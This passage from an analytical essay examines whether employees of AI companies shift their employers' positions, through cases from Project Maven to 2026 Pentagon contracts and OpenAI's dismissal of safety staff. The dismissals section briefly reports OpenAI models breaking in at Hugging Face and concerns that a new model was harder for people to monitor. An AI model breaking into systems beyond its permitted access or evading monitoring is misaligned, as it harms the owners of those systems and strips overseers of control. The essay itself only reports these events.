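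Other research on American companies has found influence in both directions. *Why Do Corporations Engage in LGBT Rights Activism?* (Maks-Solomon and Drewry, 2021) found that large companies with LGBT employee groups were more likely to take public positions on LGBT rights, though companies that welcome such groups may have been more willing to speak out anyway. *Do CEOs Affect Employees' Political Choices?* (Babenko, Fedaseyeu and Zhang, 2020) found that employees gave almost three times as much to candidates their chief executive supported as to other candidates. The pattern also held when chief executives changed, which suggests that leaders influence their staff's donations as well as hiring people who agree with them.

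Li's finding probably has little relevance to the big AI super PACs, because staff who refuse to donate can't stop founders and investors from giving their own money.

### Google and Project Maven, 2018

In September 2017 Google became a subcontractor on Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage. After the contract became public in March 2018, more than 4,000 employees signed a petition asking Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to take the company out of "the business of war", according to Bloomberg's *Google petition threatens Pentagon cloud contracts* (2018). That was about 5% of its roughly 85,000 employees. The Intercept (2018) reported that nearly a dozen people resigned and that more than 700 academics signed their own letter. On June 1 the head of Google's cloud business, Diane Greene, told her team that Google would not renew the contract when it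 expired in March 2019.

Google mostly had commercial reasons to keep the contract. It was worth only $9 million, but internal emails showed that executives expected it to grow to more than $250 million and hoped it would lead to larger defense deals. Google was also competing for two Pentagon cloud contracts worth up to $10 billion and $8 billion, though it was unlikely to win either. But a senior defense official had called the disagreement inside Google "baggage" that made the company a less attractive partner, so the protest was also losing Google business.

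Staff pressure best explains Google's decision not to renew its Pentagon contract, though bad publicity may also have played a part. Wakabayashi and Shane (2018) reported in *Google will not renew Pentagon contract that upset employees* that the company hoped to prevent a staff rebellion.

Google partly conceded in the AI principles it published that month. It promised not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates "internationally accepted norms", but said it would keep working with the military on cybersecurity, training, recruitment and search and rescue. Some of the protesters would have accepted this. Google's AI chief, Jeff Dean, had reservations about autonomous weapons but was happy for the military to use Gmail. Employees who wanted no part in war got much less than they asked for.

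In February 2025, six years and eight months after making the pledge, Google removed both promises, as Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) reported. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, mentioned global competition and wrote that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments with shared values should work together on national security. The change came a few weeks after Pichai attended Donald Trump's inauguration, so Google may have wanted to please the new administration or compete for its contracts.

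By the two-year standard, Maven is a clear case of staff changing a company's conduct. It also shows that a company can withdraw a voluntary promise whenever circumstances change, which it can't do with a law.

### OpenAI's staff and Sam Altman, 2023

OpenAI's board fired Altman on November 17, 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Microsoft and other investors pressed the board over the weekend to take him back, but it appointed a second interim chief executive instead. On November 20, more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, unless the board resigned and reinstated Altman. Within two days the board agreed to his return.

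Investors and staff both wanted Altman reinstated, which would normally make it hard to tell whose pressure worked. But the board had resisted when only the investors were pressing it, and it gave way after nearly all the staff threatened to leave. Staff pressure was probably decisive, since an AI company can do little without its researchers. Altman was still chief executive three years later.

The OpenAI staff letter calling for Sam Altman's return is the strongest example of staff power at any AI company, and it supported a founder. According to Fortune (2024), three board members who focused on the safety of artificial general intelligence lost their seats. One was Ilya Sutskever, who had voted to fire Altman and then signed the letter.

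The letter doesn't show that most staff opposed safety work or regulation. Many probably trusted Altman, disliked how little the board had explained, or feared that the company would collapse. Employees also had money at stake, because they expected to sell some of their stock in a planned share sale that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. But the episode is good evidence that giving technical staff more power doesn't always make a company more cautious.

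### Staff who backed S.B. 1047, 2024

S.B. 1047 is the best case for the narrower question of regulation. The California bill would have required developers to take safety measures for models that cost at least $100 million to train, and it would have protected whistleblowers.

OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill in an August 21 letter to its author, State Senator Scott Wiener. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, argued that only the federal government has the expertise to deal with threats such as biological and nuclear weapons, and that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation. He supported several federal bills, including one to give the new US AI Safety Institute congressional backing, and accepted that states could regulate deepfakes or bias in hiring. He also warned that the bill could lead engineers to leave California.

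Two days later, Saunders and Kokotajlo (2024), who had both left OpenAI, accused the company of choosing to "fearmonger and offer excuses". They contrasted OpenAI with Anthropic, which had asked for specific changes and then decided that the bill was probably beneficial. Fortune (2024) reports that Anthropic still worried about overly broad enforcement.

On September 9, current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta published a statement supporting the bill. They wrote that the most powerful models might soon create severe risks, and that it was "feasible and appropriate" for companies to test for those risks and adopt reasonable safeguards. Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024) reported about 120 signers, including Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's research on controlling very capable AI.

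The 37 signers who worked at companies opposing the bill are the most informative, because they publicly contradicted their employers on a specific law. Neither the 2024 letter on the right to warn nor the 2026 pacing letter required that. Tech.co's *AI Workers Rebel Against Employers to Back Safety Bill* quotes a count of 19 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and three at Meta. But OpenAI had more than a thousand employees, so its 15 signers were less than 1.5% of its staff. Anthropic had already judged the bill worthwhile, so its employees' signatures can't show whether staff changed the company's position.

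The companies that opposed the bill did not change their positions. A few months after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, OpenAI, Google and Meta all asked the White House for a federal override of state AI laws. But the statement was a weak attempt to persuade the companies, because it came after both houses of the legislature had passed the bill and the companies had taken public positions. Its signers were mainly trying to persuade Newsom.

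S.B. 53, the milder law that California passed a year later, made companies' existing voluntary commitments binding, according to a press release from the California State Senate. A company might therefore have objected less to S.B. 53 than to S.B. 1047 because the newer bill was weaker, not because staff had moderated the company's position.

Staff can also influence a law without moderating their employer's politics. In June 2024 the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis for legislators, opened by quoting the right-to-warn letter from two weeks earlier. We don't know whether the quotation changed any votes, but legislators had at least heard from people inside the companies as well as their lobbyists. If staff mostly affect regulation this way, a test that looks only at companies' positions will miss most of their influence.

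### "We Will Not Be Divided", 2026

In early 2026 the Pentagon wanted AI companies to let it use their models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to let its models be used for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Employees of Google and OpenAI then published an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided". Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* reported that the letter asked their leaders to "put aside their differences" and keep refusing the same two uses.

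The Decoder reports that the open letter's first signers were about 175 people at Google and nearly 50 at OpenAI. The letter eventually had nearly a thousand signatures, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. More than 100 of Google's AI employees made a similar demand in a letter to Jeff Dean, The Decoder also reports. Unions and other groups representing workers at Amazon, Microsoft and Google's parent company made a related request, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s Feud With Pentagon Mushrooms Into Broader Battle* (2026).

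Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, reports that OpenAI, Google, Amazon and Microsoft each accepted terms that allow any lawful use or something similar. The government had given them a strong reason to accept by ordering the military and its contractors to stop using Anthropic's products and labeling Anthropic a "supply chain risk". A company that sided with its staff could expect the same treatment.

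#### OpenAI's renegotiation

OpenAI had publicly supported Anthropic's limits before it signed its own deal. The reversal caused dissent among staff and a customer boycott of ChatGPT. Fortune (2026) reported that Caitlin Kalinowski, who had led OpenAI's hardware and robotics work, left over the dispute. Altman then apologized for a deal he called "sloppy and opportunistic" and said the company would renegotiate parts of it.

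That was a move toward the staff's position, but the boycott could explain it just as well. How far OpenAI moved is also unclear. Charlie Bullock, the AI law researcher, told Nolan that OpenAI's contract seemed to guarantee that the government would not use the models for certain kinds of domestic surveillance. But he added that OpenAI had published only a small part of the contract, and that other clauses might undermine the guarantee.

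#### Google's refusal to change course

Google reached its agreement about two months later. When the news leaked, close to 600 employees signed a letter against it, and the number later rose to around a thousand. Google told its staff in a memo that it "proudly" works with the military. Under its contract, the technology "is not intended for" mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without human oversight, but experts say this wording puts no enforceable duty on the Pentagon. Bullock reads the contract as even requiring Google to remove technical safeguards that block any lawful use the government wants.

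A thousand signers are about 0.6% of the more than 180,000 people who work for Google's parent company, compared with about 5% in 2018. Employees told Nolan the protest was weaker partly because layoffs have made people more worried about their jobs, and because some managers may expect AI to replace engineers. A former employee who resigned over Maven said Google learned from that protest and shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network. A Google DeepMind researcher said many colleagues had not heard of the deal.

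These explanations are plausible, but they come from people on one side of the dispute. Google also had less reason to worry about its reputation in 2026, because its main competitors had already signed. In 2018, Google could give up a small contract without a fight with the government.

Comparing OpenAI and Google suggests that outside pressure mattered more than the number of signatures. Employees at both companies signed the same letter, and both companies were dealing with the same customer. Google had more signers at first, although they were probably a smaller share of its staff. OpenAI faced a boycott and heavy press attention and made some concessions, while Google faced less of both and made none. Two companies are too few to prove this, but the comparison gives campaigners reason not to rely on petitions alone.

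### OpenAI's dismissals, October 2026

OpenAI fired three members of its safety staff around the start of October 2026: researchers Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, and program manager Jasmine Wang. The company says they broke clear rules on handling sensitive information. It called this a "breach of trust" and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct involving several violations, but that it did not say publicly what each person had done.

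The three published their own account on October 8. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, say they followed the company's rules as they understood them:

- Korbak was the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that OpenAI had asked to investigate its models' break-in at Hugging Face. He says OpenAI told him verbally that it was firing him because of how he communicated with METR. The three say that OpenAI was still writing its rules for the investigation while he worked on it.
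- Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting. She says she asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it, but it failed to do so. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she told the executive within minutes.
- Balesni was working with other companies on keeping models "monitorable", which means that people can check a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. He says he removed sensitive details before he shared documents, and that board members and senior executives knew about the work. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

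They also deny leaking information for a September article about whether one of OpenAI's newest models was harder to monitor.

Both accounts could be partly true. Three employees may have broken a real rule, but managers may enforce that rule more strictly against people whose work is inconvenient. Testing this would require the written policies that applied on each date and evidence of whether other employees did similar things and kept their jobs. OpenAI has a duty to protect personnel information, so its silence on the details is weak evidence against it.

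The test for moderation is inconclusive so far. The three asked OpenAI to give outside auditors continuing access, preserve its ability to monitor models, and write clear rules for employees who work with safety groups. But Altman had already promised on September 12 that independent evaluators would have access similar to employees' access. If OpenAI keeps that promise, it may only be doing what it had already planned. Ending its work with METR would support the trio's fear that OpenAI was using the dismissals as a pretext.

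The dismissals may still affect what other employees do. The letter's signers say former colleagues are afraid to speak, though the signers have an obvious interest in saying so. The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* describes an earlier case, the dismissal of Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov. Even if every dismissal was justified, an employee who doesn't know which conversations with outsiders are allowed will probably have fewer of them.

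### Donations by staff and by executives

Donation records could show whether technical staff and their leaders want different things from politicians. Federal campaigns must report the employer and occupation of anyone who gives them more than $200, so a researcher could add up the gifts from engineers at each frontier company. But reporting on AI money in the 2026 elections concentrates on executives and investors and doesn't allow a fair comparison with their staff.

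Employees' donations would be much smaller than those of founders and investors in any case. In 2026, an individual could give a candidate at most $7,000 across the primary and general elections. About 143 employees would have to give that much to match Amodei's $1 million donation to Public First, and more than 7,100 to match the $50 million that Andreessen and Horowitz gave to Leading the Future. Employees may also give unlimited sums to super PACs, but few can spare millions of dollars.

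OpenAI would be the most interesting company to examine, because its president is one of the main donors to Leading the Future, the network that wants light regulation. Researchers could compare how many of OpenAI's technical staff gave to candidates the network attacked with how many gave to those it supported, perhaps in primaries, where both sides belong to the same party. If most gave to the candidates under attack, that would be good evidence of a disagreement over AI policy. It wouldn't show moderation unless OpenAI or its president then changed position, and even then the network's expensive defeats in November might explain the change.

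### Reasons to doubt staff influence

Companies and their staff may agree because companies attract people who already share their views. Anthropic's founders emphasized safety from the beginning, so people who worry about AI are more likely to apply there. Its staff and leaders would then hold similar views on testing or the pace of AI development even if neither group had persuaded the other. Researchers could check for this by comparing employees who joined before a company took a position with those who joined afterward. If the newer employees agree with the position more, selection probably explains some of the agreement.

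Critics also leave. Fortune (2024) reported that around half of OpenAI's safety-focused staff had left by August 2024. When Leike left that May, he wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Axios, *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit*, 2024). He and OpenAI co-founder John Schulman both moved to Anthropic.

Departures can quickly change the balance of opinion inside a company. Suppose 300 of a company's 1,000 employees want it to support stricter rules, and half of those 300 leave. The share who want stricter rules falls from 30% to about 18% (150 of 850) without anyone changing their mind. If those who leave all join a competitor that already supports stricter rules, the two companies' politics move further apart. But people who leave can speak more freely, as Saunders and Kokotajlo did about S.B. 1047, so departures may reduce staff influence inside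 a company while increasing it in legislatures.

Managers can also use staff letters for their own purposes. The 2023 petition gave Altman a way to defeat the board that had fired him, and several senior executives signed it. Altman also said that OpenAI helped shape the wording of the pacing letter. A company negotiating with the government could point to a staff petition and say it would lose its best engineers if it gave in. A letter can thus strengthen leaders' position without changing their minds. Checking what management wanted before the letter appeared helps, though leaders don't always say.

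### Pledges to stop work together

Some people who want AI development to slow down have proposed that researchers make conditional pledges, which economists call assurance contracts. Each researcher would promise to stop certain work only once enough others had made the same promise, so that nobody would have to give up a job without having any effect.

The success of a pledge to stop work depends heavily on how many signatures it needs to take effect. Suppose a company has 100 researchers and needs any 60 of them to continue a project. If 30 stop, the other 70 can finish the work, but if 50 stop, the company has to pause the project or hire replacements. With a threshold of 30, the signers would lose their jobs and achieve little, while a pledge that required 50 might never get enough signatures.

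OpenAI's 2023 petition worked in a similar way, since its signers could see that almost everyone else had signed. Microsoft also had jobs ready for everyone, and the board could meet the demand with a single decision. A pledge to slow AI would have neither advantage, and researchers would have to agree on what counts as stopping work and when to start again.

The pledge also faces practical obstacles. Someone trustworthy would have to keep the signers' names secret until enough people had signed, because a company could otherwise dismiss the first signers. Once the signers left, the company could offer large bonuses to anyone who came back. A pledge at one company would help its competitors, so researchers at several companies, and probably in more than one country, would have to join. US law protects many employees who stop work together over pay and conditions, but that protection might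 not cover a dispute over how fast a company develops its products. Automation also weakens such a pledge, because a company that needs fewer researchers can more easily carry on without those who leave.

It's also unclear how many people would keep such a promise. Nearly a third of the researchers in Zhang and colleagues' survey said they would resign, or threaten to, over work on autonomous weapons, but Project Maven led to fewer than a dozen reported resignations at Google. Maven is an imperfect comparison because it analyzed drone footage and Google backed down before most employees had to choose. Still, organizers should expect far fewer resignations than surveys suggest.

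| Case | What the staff wanted | What followed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Project Maven, 2018 | An end to the contract and to military work | Google let the contract lapse and made a pledge on weapons, which it dropped in 2025 | Moved |
| OpenAI, petition for Altman, 2023 | Altman's return and a new board | The board agreed within two days | Moved, but not on regulation |
| OpenAI, Google and Meta, S.B. 1047, 2024 | Support for the bill | The companies kept opposing it and later sought a federal override of state laws | Did not move |
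| OpenAI, "We Will Not Be Divided", 2026 | Refusal of two military uses | OpenAI signed, then renegotiated after staff dissent and a customer boycott | Cannot tell |
| Google, "We Will Not Be Divided", 2026 | Refusal of the same two uses | Google signed and defended the deal | Did not move |
| OpenAI, dismissals, 2026 | Access for auditors, models that people can monitor, and clear rules | OpenAI defended the dismissals, and its promise on auditors predates them | Cannot tell |
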